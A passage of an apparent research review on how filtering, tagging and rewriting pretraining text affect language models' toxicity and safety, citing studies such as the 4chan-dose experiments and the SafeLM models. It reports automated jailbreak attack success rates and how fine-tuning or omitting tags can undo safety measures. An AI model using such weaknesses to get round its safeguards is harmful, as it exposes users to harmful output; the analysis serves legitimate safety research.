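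Loss of text is again a poor explanation, because the quality filter removed more than half of C4 and identification still improved by 1.8%. The size of the harm is less clear, because most of the 5.2% drop at the strictest C4 setting came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful posts designed to be hard for classifiers. The models' score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's fourth round of posts (chance is 50), but by less than two points on the two other datasets.

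Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, since other methods can reduce its toxic output later. They did not test pretraining for recognition together with those later methods.

### Why a quality filter can raise toxicity

The quality filter in this study was a classifier Google had used for its PaLM models. It favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The mildest version kept 91% of C4 and raised toxic generation by 7.3%. Three stricter versions raised it by 9.6% to 11.1%.

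Books offer part of an explanation. They are the most profane and sexually explicit source in the Pile, but they also score well on quality, so a filter that discards adverts and garbled pages leaves a larger share of this kind of writing. A model trained without books generated 6.2% less toxicity. Removing Wikipedia, which makes up only 2% of the Pile, raised toxic generation by 4.2%, so the supply of harmless text may matter as well.

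The composition of the corpus can't be the whole explanation, because an inverse filter that removed the *highest*-quality text from C4 also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Chance may have contributed. All five quality-filtered models share a single comparison model, and if that model happened to produce unusually little toxic text, every filter would look harmful. For full C4, Longpre and colleagues report a toxic completion rate on the identity templates of 3.4% in the quality experiment and 3.9% in the toxicity experiment. Against the baseline from the toxicity experiment, the quality-filtered models' increases shrink to roughly 3% to 6%.

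Even the smaller increases should concern developers who use both quality and toxicity filters. A page's quality score doesn't reliably predict its effect on toxicity, and the two filters may partly cancel each other out.

### Random removal, rewriting and influence

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the missing control on a much smaller scale. Their models resemble BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, and were trained on 100 million words. Two classifiers marked 3.39% of the training sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites and slightly lowered its performance on language tests. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much.

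That is evidence for claim 4, that choosing text by its score does more than removing the same amount of text without regard to toxicity. However, the experiment measured which sentences the model preferred, not how toxic its own writing was. Trhlik and colleagues also describe repeating a separate experiment on gender balance with different seeds, but they don't describe doing so for this one.

They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them. Bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model brought its own style and biases into the corpus.

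*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports better results from rewriting, with lower toxicity in several recent base models. Models trained on the rewritten text also gave shorter responses to toxic prompts, and a shorter response is less likely to contain something toxic. But toxic word stems also became rarer per thousand tokens, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) scores training data differently, aiming to predict its effect on the model's behaviour. It finds the tokens that most increase toxicity by using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's behaviour. It then suppresses the effect of those tokens during training, and reports up to a tenfold reduction in toxicity compared with uncensored models.

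### Measured doses of 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a Harvard team separate from the DCLM group, tested leaving toxic text in pretraining data and dealing with toxic output afterwards, which Longpre and colleagues had recommended but not tested. They mixed C4, which they treated as clean, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, and did not score individual documents. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so they knew from the recipe how the training sets differed in toxicity. Even the 0% set contained some toxic text, because C4 includes some toxic pages.

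They trained two 1-billion-parameter Olmo models with different seeds at each dose. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so adding 4chan increased the training data from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. General ability barely changed. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Differences in general ability are therefore unlikely to explain large changes in toxicity.

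On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, the base model's toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text in its training data, up to a share of 20%. Li and colleagues plot the whole series but give exact scores for only two points. The toxicity score was 41.4 out of 100 with no 4chan text and 49.5 with 10%. On openings from RealToxicityPrompts, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1.

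Li and colleagues then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and activation steering, which changes the network's internal activity as it generates text. For steering, they found the 30 attention heads, small components of the network, whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text. They then shifted that activity in the harmless direction by a small, medium or large amount.

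| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
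| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The loss columns give the prediction error on ordinary web text, and a higher number means a less capable model. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two on both sets of prompts.

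The gap after supervised fine-tuning is about two points, too small to distinguish confidently from noise with two seeds per dose. After DPO, the gap is 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on the other prompts. Seed variance would have to be large to produce gaps of that size by chance.

Toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data increased, then rose at higher shares. With DPO, ToxiGen toxicity was 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 at 4chan shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Steered models were least toxic at about 10%, and at higher shares they were still less toxic than the model with no 4chan.

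Resistance to attack is less certain. Li and colleagues searched automatically for text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, this attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the model trained without 4chan data and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, even when the standard error reflects only the number of requests and not variation between training runs.

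### Does a cleaner representation explain the reversal?

Li and colleagues think that training on toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal activity. If toxicity shares a direction with informal speech, for example, suppressing one also suppresses the other. More examples of toxicity might give toxicity a direction that overlaps less with other concepts.

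They measured this overlap, which they call entanglement, in a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. If vᵢ is the direction for pattern i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

the largest overlap with any other pattern. A value of 0 means that the pattern has a direction to itself. Rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell sharply as the training data included more of them. Ten seeds for each data mix make this the best replicated part of the study, but the network is very far from a language model.

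In the Olmo models, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads reached high accuracy. The interval treats the heads of two models as the sample, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. The probe results also don't cover the 10% dose, where steering worked best. Finally, probe accuracy doesn't measure how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts, which is what the proposed mechanism concerns.

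The loss figures test this mechanism more directly. If training on 4chan makes toxicity overlap less with other concepts, steering should do less damage to the general ability of a model trained on it. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. Strong steering raised it by 0.28 in the model trained without 4chan data and by 0.61 in the model trained with 10% 4chan data, the opposite of what the mechanism predicts.

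Steering at the same strength also removed more toxicity from the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare the models at roughly equal loss. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, close to the other model's 2.88 under strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen sentences, which may be why the 4chan model did so much better there. With gentler steering, the 4chan model had the better trade-off between toxicity and loss on both sets. The results therefore partly support the mechanism, mainly when steering is mild.

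A simpler possibility is also that a model may learn toxicity as part of a recognisable 4chan style, since posts there have their own slang, layout and common subjects. A prompt for respectful text, or training on polite answers, could then switch off the whole style. Toxic remarks scattered through ordinary web pages might be harder to isolate. Adding the same amount of text from a civil forum instead would help to test this and control for the extra tokens that the 4chan models were trained on. Another arm of the experiment could use toxic passages written in the style of ordinary web pages.

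### Base-model toxicity and final toxicity

Whatever the mechanism, simple arithmetic shows how the sign can reverse. Let d be the share of toxic text in pretraining, B(d) the toxicity of the base model, and R(d) the amount that later treatment removes. The toxicity of the final model is

F(d) = B(d) − R(d).

Adding toxic text makes the final model less toxic whenever the toxicity removed by detoxification (R) rises more than the toxicity before detoxification (B). On ToxiGen, B rose by 8 points when the share of 4chan data went from 0 to 10%. The prompt for respectful output removed 9 points from the model without 4chan data and 20 from the model with it, so R rose by 11 points and final toxicity fell by 3. At high doses, B may rise faster than R, which would explain why final toxicity was lowest at a moderate dose.

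The toxicity score predicts B fairly well. In all three studies of toxic generation, by Gehman, Longpre, Li and their colleagues, base models trained on text that was more toxic overall generally wrote more toxic text. The score would predict F equally well only if later treatment removed about the same amount of toxicity regardless of the pretraining data, and in Li and colleagues' models it did not. The size of R also depends on the method. Models that started from the same two pretraining mixes were 2 points apart on ToxiGen after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points apart after DPO, so no score computed from the documents alone could have predicted both results. The SafeLM models may show a related problem, since attack success rose when pretraining used only the text with the safest scores.

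These results come from 1-billion-parameter models and a forum chosen for being extreme, so they are weak grounds for adding abusive text to a large model's training data. They give more reason to doubt that a filter that improves the base model will also improve the assistant. The case for filtering is stronger when a developer releases the base model, because users can run it without the prompt, steering or preference training. Without these, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was the more toxic of the two.

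## Tagging pretraining text with its score

A developer who wants a model to learn from toxic text without imitating it can tag the text instead of deleting it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method, called conditional training, with filtering and three other ways of using the same scores. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, so the experiment was small even for 2023.

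Each of the three tasks had its own automatic scorer. For toxicity, Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, gave each sentence a probability of being toxic. For personal information, a program called Scrubadub counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For Python style, a checker called pycodestyle counted each line's violations of PEP 8, a Python style guide. The first two tasks used text from the Pile, and the third used Python files from GitHub.

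### One document under three losses

Let a document x consist of sentences x¹ to xⁿ. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a text, and s the harm score of a sentence. Ordinary training minimises

L(x) = −log π(x¹, x², …, xⁿ).

Filtering applies the same loss only to documents whose average score is low enough:

L(x) = −log π(x¹, x², …, xⁿ) if the mean of s(x¹), …, s(xⁿ) is below t, and 0 otherwise.

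Conditional training keeps every document and inserts a token cⁱ before each sentence:

L(x) = −log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ),

where cⁱ is the good token if s(xⁱ) is no higher than the threshold t, and the bad token if it is higher.

Unlikelihood training, another of the five methods, lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight that shrinks as the harm score rises. The fifth method is a variant of reward-weighted regression.

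Take an invented document of three sentences, with invented toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Score | Token |
|---|---|---|
| The match ended two-all. | 0.0002 | good |
| The referee is a brainless idiot. | 0.97 | bad |
| The replay is on Saturday. | 0.0003 | good |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write all three sentences. The document's average score is 0.32, far above the 0.00078 filtering threshold that Korbak and colleagues list for this task, so filtering discards the football news along with the insult.

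Conditional training turns the document into six parts: the good token, the result, the bad token, the insult, the good token and the replay. The model learns to predict each part from the parts before it. Insults become likely after the bad token and unlikely after the good one. The model also learns to predict the tokens themselves, so it learns that a bad token may follow a football result.

A model trained this way can also generate the tokens itself. Korbak and colleagues start each sample with the good token, but the model might write "The match ended two-all" and then produce a bad token, followed by an insult. For toxicity and personal information, they therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero during sampling, so the model continues to its next sentence without producing a token. They also left a random 1% of training sentences untagged, which slightly improved general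 ability.

A sentence got the good token only if its toxicity probability was below 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800, so the bad token probably covered many sentences that few readers would mind.

### What the good token changed

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 short samples from each model and averaged their scores. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged model with the good token, about a thirteenfold reduction. By average score, filtering ranked first or second on each task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But on personal information and Python style, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method did, judged by how far the model's predictions departed from those of a much larger model. The filtered models were trained on their remaining documents several times to reach the same token count, which may account for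 some of the loss.

The tagged models also did better on prompts designed to provoke bad output. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, wrote these prompts, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. After ten rounds, the tagged models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were still as low as a tenth of the ordinary models'. Scores kept rising from round to round without clearly leveling off.

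Results on the most damaging individual prompts were more mixed. For toxicity, replies to each model's worst prompt listed in the paper had an average score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the tagged one. For personal information, the tagged model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036. Its worst prompt there was a row of made-up email addresses, a pattern that a language model readily continues.

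Tagging had little effect on capability outside code. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the ordinary model scored 72.1, the model tagged for toxicity 71.4, and the model tagged for personal information 72.5. Repeating the fine-tuning changed these averages by about as much. On HumanEval, a coding test, the tagged model scored below the ordinary one. Of the methods tested, only filtering matched the ordinary model, and it did so when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

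Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback works as well when it starts late. They trained models normally on half or 90% of the text and used the scores only for the rest. On personal information, where lower is better, tagging throughout gave a final score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when tagging covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because tagging throughout also gave the model two to ten times as much tagged text. In addition, adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model hurt its performance for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the shortest fine-tuning run had only about 300 million.

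### When the labelling scorer is also the judge

The programs that labelled the training text also produced all of these behavioural scores. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose which training sentences got the good token and to judge whether the model's sentences were toxic. They also used the scores of the model's samples, along with closeness to GPT-3, to choose the threshold.

The trouble is easiest to see in what conditional training aims at. If p(x) is the distribution of ordinary text, a model that learns its lesson perfectly writes from

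p(x | good) = p(x) · P(good | x) / P(good),

where P(good | x) is the scorer's verdict on x. Human opinion of x doesn't appear anywhere. Suppose a scorer gave a bad mark to every sentence containing the letter q. A well-trained model would avoid q after the good token, the scorer would find no bad sentences, and the experiment would report a complete success.

The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore shows that the model learned Detoxify's distinction and can write text on one side of it when prompted. This is a meaningful result, because the two reward-weighting methods used the same scores and improved only slightly on ordinary training. Since the scorer was held constant, the comparison is good evidence about the methods, but much weaker evidence about whether the score measures the right thing.

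Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 sentences are toxic. The scorer flags 30 of them, along with 10 harmless sentences that all mention gay people. A model that perfectly imitates the other 960 sentences has a measured toxicity rate of zero. Its actual rate is 10 in 960, or about 1%, down from 4%. The model has also stopped writing harmless sentences like the 10 that were flagged, and the test counts this as part of the improvement.

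How much this matters depends on the task. PEP 8 is a list of rules, so a program that checks them is close to the truth by definition, and using it twice does little harm. Detecting personal information involves more guesswork. Toxicity is a matter of judgment, and judges disagree. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) notes that the people who compared model outputs for two well-known training projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. He doubts that developers can ever be certain they have the right scoring function.

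An earlier study of filtering, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), checked Perspective's scores against human ratings. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered by Perspective, and also tried methods that act during generation. They scored the output with Perspective, then had people rate 300 samples per setting. Average human toxicity ratings fell largely in step with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was real. But after strong treatment, people judged most of the samples that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's samples that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

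The scorer also produced a difference between dialects that human raters did not see. When tweets served as prompts, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of tweets in African American English and 14% of tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

Welbl and colleagues found that such errors pass into the model too. Filtering made all text harder for the model to predict, especially tweets in African American English and text about ethnic minorities. A tagged model should show a similar bias after the good token, because the sentences a filter would remove never follow that token in training. It would still have been trained on those sentences, though, and could generate them without the tag. Korbak and colleagues ran no human evaluation that would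 reveal either effect.

Grading with a second scorer is an easy partial remedy. For one treatment, Welbl and colleagues rejected bad samples with a separate classifier and graded the output with Perspective. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation still fell from 44% to 5%. The two scorers may share some mistakes, because the separate classifier also learned from public comments labelled for toxicity, but they can't share all of them.

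### Plain-language tags in larger models

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested tags made of ordinary words on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They split a large corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample with Perspective. Their first method, MEDA, adds "toxicity: 0.5" before samples that score at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before those that score below 0.1. The second, INST, uses a phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods tag 90% of the toxic samples and leave samples that score between the two thresholds untagged.

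Extra non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones in the filtered models' training data, so every model trained on the same number of samples. The table shows how much each method reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. That chance was 35% to 37% for the ordinary models.

| Parameters | Filtering | MEDA, no tag in prompt | MEDA, non-toxic tag | INST, no tag in prompt | INST, non-toxic tag |
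|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 16.0% | 11.0% | 51.2% | 5.4% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 16.5% | 9.1% | 57.4% | 9.2% | 63.5% |
| 8.3 billion | 19.6% | not run | not run | 13.4% | 69.5% |

With its tag, INST reduced toxicity three to four times as much as filtering did, but the comparison favors tagging. The filter removed only samples that scored 0.5 or more, while the non-toxic tag marked samples below 0.1, so the tag prompts the model for much cleaner text than the filtered model saw on average. Stricter filters narrowed the gap. In a smaller run, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 roughly doubled the reduction in toxicity, from 18.5% to 36.8%.

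Part of INST's advantage may also come from the wording of its tag. A request in English for non-toxic text can make even an ordinary model's output less toxic, as the prompt for respectful output did in the 4chan experiments. Prabhumoye and colleagues report no result for ordinary models with the tag in the prompt, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from tagged pretraining and how much from the wording alone. Korbak's special tokens avoid this problem because they mean nothing to a model that has not trained on them.

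When Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged text with Perspective's exact score to two decimal places, toxicity fell by only 7%, much less than with the two fixed values. Perhaps each score appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant. However, *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality or subject tags placed before the text speed up pretraining only when they are fine-grained.

Perspective again both labeled the pretraining text and graded the model's output. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier finding that Perspective's scores correlate at 0.97 with human evaluation. Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective agreed closely with human ratings on average, but most of the outputs it scored as highly toxic from their heavily detoxified models were false positives.

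Google added toxicity tokens to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a large model from the same year. Korbak and colleagues mention that this gave good results for toxicity, but they cite no figure. PaLM 2 is therefore evidence that a developer can use tagging in a full-scale training run, though it provides hardly any evidence about the size of the effect. The SafeLM models later combined a harmfulness tag with several other safety measures. Tags can also describe things other than values. For example, the pretraining text in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has labels for content type, language, domain and source.

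### A switch or a better default

Filtering experiments measure how the model behaves by default, while tagging experiments test whether the score can control its behavior, so that it acts differently with the good token than with the bad one. Tagging can succeed at this even if the model's default behavior has not changed.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set out the reason in an equation for text from two sources. With good and bad text as the sources, it becomes

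P(next word | text) = P(next word | text, good) · P(good | text) + P(next word | text, bad) · P(bad | text).

Without a tag, the model predicts a mix of high-scoring and low-scoring text, weighted by how likely each is given the text so far. A model trained without tags does the same. If tags are missing from the training data only at random, as in the untagged 1% of Korbak's sentences, tagging gives no reason to expect better behavior when the prompt has no tag.

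The MEDA and INST models did become less toxic without a tag, by 5% to 13%. This may be because the absence of a tag was itself a sign of harmless text. Since 90% of toxic samples carried a tag and most other samples did not, toxic text made up about 0.6% of the untagged samples in the INST data, compared with 4.1% of the whole corpus.

For the 357-million-parameter model, Prabhumoye and colleagues also raised the share of samples with the non-toxic phrase from 3.8% to 17.3% and then to 31.1%. When the prompt included the phrase, the reduction in toxicity grew from 27.4% to 48.2% and then to 59.7%. Without the phrase, the reductions were 3.9%, 6.8% and 5.4%. Adding the phrase to more samples therefore strengthened the model's response to it but had little effect on toxicity when the prompt left it out.

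Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found similar results with quality scores in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model rate documents on a five-step quality scale, then put each rating before its document's text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on this tagged text averaged 48.7 on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary model. In related runs that continued from a partly trained model, the gain disappeared when the prompt had no rating.

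That study also shows how to test a tag fairly. It used mathematics problems, which have right answers, so the model that labelled the documents had no part in the grading. Cui and colleagues also put the same ratings in the ordinary model's prompts, which avoids the wording problem in the INST results. A value-tagging study could copy both features, using human ratings or two-choice scenarios instead of mathematics problems.

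Tags give a developer limited control over a downloadable model, because users can leave out the good token or type the bad one. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic tag would produce toxic text. A hostile prompt can also counteract a tag that is still in place, because the model treats the tag as just one part of the text. For example, a prompt containing a list of email addresses makes the model likely to produce another. Castillo and colleagues therefore feed the labels into the model through a separate channel that the prompt can't alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated the comparison methods. Its labels describe 844 groups of features found in another model's internal activity, rather than values, so the result is evidence that a separate channel makes labels harder to override, but not evidence for any value score.

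Tagging has an advantage over filtering as a test of the score, though, because a researcher can give one trained model the same prompts with the good token, the bad token and neither. The three sets of answers come from the same weights, so differences in topic coverage, general knowledge or random seed can't explain why they diverge. Researchers still need to repeat the training to learn how consistently the recipe produces the result.

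The same design could show whether tagging text with a score also changes behavior that the score doesn't measure. Korbak's and Prabhumoye's teams checked general ability, and Prabhumoye's also checked recognition of offensive text. Neither tested whether a model given the good token behaves more honestly or declines to help with a fraud. It might not, because a well-written scam email is courteous and a toxicity scorer would probably give it the good token.

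## Graded harm scores in the SafeLM models

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and treated documents differently depending on their score. The scale covers illegal activity and dangerous advice as well as insults, so it would flag a courteous scam email that a toxicity scorer would probably pass. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as many tokens as Korbak and colleagues used for their tagged models.

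### What the score measures

A language model is prompted to give each text the highest score whose description fits. A text that suits every audience, including children, gets a 0. Mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol gets a 1. A brief mention of politics or religion gets a 2, as does mild medical advice without a disclaimer. Stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content get a 3. Slurs, conspiracy theories and detailed advice that could lead to harm get a 4. Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts and the publication of personal details get a 5, the top score. The landlord's post about the lockout contains no rude words, but it could get a 4 as harmful legal advice or a 5 for promoting an illegal act.

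The scale therefore measures suitability for a classroom as well as danger. A developer who keeps only score-0 text discards the landlord's post and also a lot of harmless writing about religion, elections and illness.

Maini and colleagues tried two kinds of lightweight scorer: small language models given the scoring prompt, and embedding classifiers, which convert a text into a list of numbers and learn to predict a score from them. The paper describes its 10,000 labels in more than one way. In the appendix, GPT-4o-mini's scores are the reference, but the worked examples show GPT-4o's verdicts. The appendix also lists a training mixture of 39,000 texts for the embedding classifiers, 9,000 of them from toxic sources such as 4chan, so it isn't clear exactly whose judgments the embedding classifiers learned to reproduce.

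Some of the small language models overreacted badly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 4 to a student's page about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The final scorer combines a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small embedding classifier called gte-base, and takes the worse of their two scores:

s(d) = max( s_Qwen(d), s_gte(d) ).

This rule favours recall over precision. On held-out text, the combined scorer gave a score of at least 1 to 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, compared with 89% for Qwen alone and 77% for gte-base alone. A word-list profanity checker flagged 3% of them. At a threshold of 3, the combined scorer's recall fell to 75%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) later used the SafeLM classifier at that threshold and marked 5.5% of its tokens as harmful. Researchers have since audited the classifier's labels.

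The combined scorer has high recall but raises many false alarms, often giving a higher score to text that GPT-4o-mini scored 0. Its F1 across all six scores is 0.36, below the 0.41 of gte-base alone. Long pages are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because gte-base reads a document in chunks of 512 tokens and keeps the highest chunk score. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless chunks, and errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless documents ten chunks long.

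### What happens to a document at each score

Maini and colleagues left documents with a score of 0 unchanged and used a Llama model to rewrite those scored 1 to 3 for middle-school pupils. Each rewrite took one of several styles, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. They prompted the model to keep the ideas, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context.

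Documents that scored 4 or 5 were the source for two synthetic datasets. RefuseWeb consists of dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request based on one of these documents and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and may suggest an alternative. The landlord's post might become a request for help faking a court order. The Moral Education dataset consists of such dialogues rewritten as articles like those on educational websites. The landlord dialogue might become an article on why landlords need a court's permission to evict.

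Some models also trained on unsafe text marked with a special token, the harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues scattered it at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of the text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Safe text never contains the tag, so a model that has learned the pattern should predict it with a probability of roughly

P(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(scorer flags this text | text so far).

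In effect, the model learns to estimate the harm score of its own text as it writes. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses that estimate to choose among several candidate continuations. It extends each by a token, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next, and keeps the most probable of the rest. If every candidate is harmful, SafeBeam still keeps some of them, because it ranks candidates against one another and applies no absolute limit.

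### Three stages of testing

Maini and colleagues tested models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included examples of refusal, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The last stage matters because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safety training. The HarmBench classifier was used to judge the answers but not to score the pretraining documents, so these results avoid the circularity of many toxicity experiments.

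The table gives attack success rates, where lower is better.

| Model and decoding | Base model | After safety tuning | After fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining, ordinary decoding | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The paper compares base models with rates of 44% and 11%, and its abstract reports a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. Both comparisons change the decoding as well as the training data. With ordinary decoding for both base models, safety pretraining lowered the rate by 15 points, and SafeBeam lowered it by another 17. SafeBeam also replaces random sampling with a search for probable text, so a plain beam search on the same model would help show how much of those 17 points is due to the tag.

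After safety tuning, the three rates are so close to zero that the test can hardly distinguish the models. The differences returned after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Maini and colleagues call the safety-pretrained models' increase marginal, but with ordinary decoding the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The gap between the two kinds of pretraining was 15.3 points in the base models and 15.8 points after GSM8K, though the prompts differ between these stages, so the match may be partly luck. The simplest reading is that mathematics training removed most of the safety tuning in both models, so the tendencies they had acquired in pretraining showed again, and that the safety-pretrained model's lower starting rate is the main reason it still had the lower rate afterward.

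That result is useful to anyone who releases a model's weights, since users often fine-tune such models. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that a company serves itself, with its safety tuning intact.

The safety-pretrained models did not refuse more of 300 harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, although later work returned to the question of over-refusal.

### The ablation

Maini and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a method at a time. They built up their training data in steps and measured attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The last column shows the average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

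| Pretraining text | Attack success | Change from the row above | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% | | 42.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | 42.7% |
| Rephrased documents (scores 1 to 3) added | 33.6% | -10.2 | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | -8.5 | |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | -5.1 | 42.9% |
| Tags added, with SafeBeam | about 8% | about -12 | |

Selecting the documents with the best scores increased attack success, the opposite of what the scores predicted. Every change that reduced attack success involved adding text or changing the decoding.

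The last step depends heavily on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model, which apparently had tags in its training data, reached 23.0%, slightly worse than the 20.0% of the model without tags. Here too, the tag gave the developer a way to control the model but did not improve its default behavior.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. Attacks on that model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tag was used in pretraining, which they take as evidence that the tag has to come early. But the 8% figure appears to come from a model trained with the full recipe, which also includes rephrased text, refusals and moral lessons, so the timing of the tag isn't the only difference between the two models.

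### Why the safest documents gave a worse model

Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe text doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns. This is plausible, since filtering toxic text out of training data weakened models' ability to recognize it, and training on some 4chan text made later detoxification more effective. Noise could also explain the result.

The ablation appears to have one training run per row, and the model card for a released version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a single random seed. If the standard error that Chang and colleagues found for a single model, 3.44 points, applied here, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. The 5-point rise from filtering and the 5-point fall from moral education are each about one standard error. The fall of 18.8 points from all documents to the full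 set of synthetic text is nearly four standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. These comparisons are rough because Chang's models were smaller and had no mathematics fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning may add variation.

Read cautiously, the results show no detectable improvement from choosing the safest documents, and only weak evidence that it does harm. The scorer let through only about 5% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini considered at all unsafe, so a failure to catch unsafe documents doesn't explain the lack of improvement. If harmful documents in this corpus were a major cause of compliance with harmful requests, removing nearly all of them should have greatly reduced that compliance. However, the "raw" corpus was already fairly clean, because much of it came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value.

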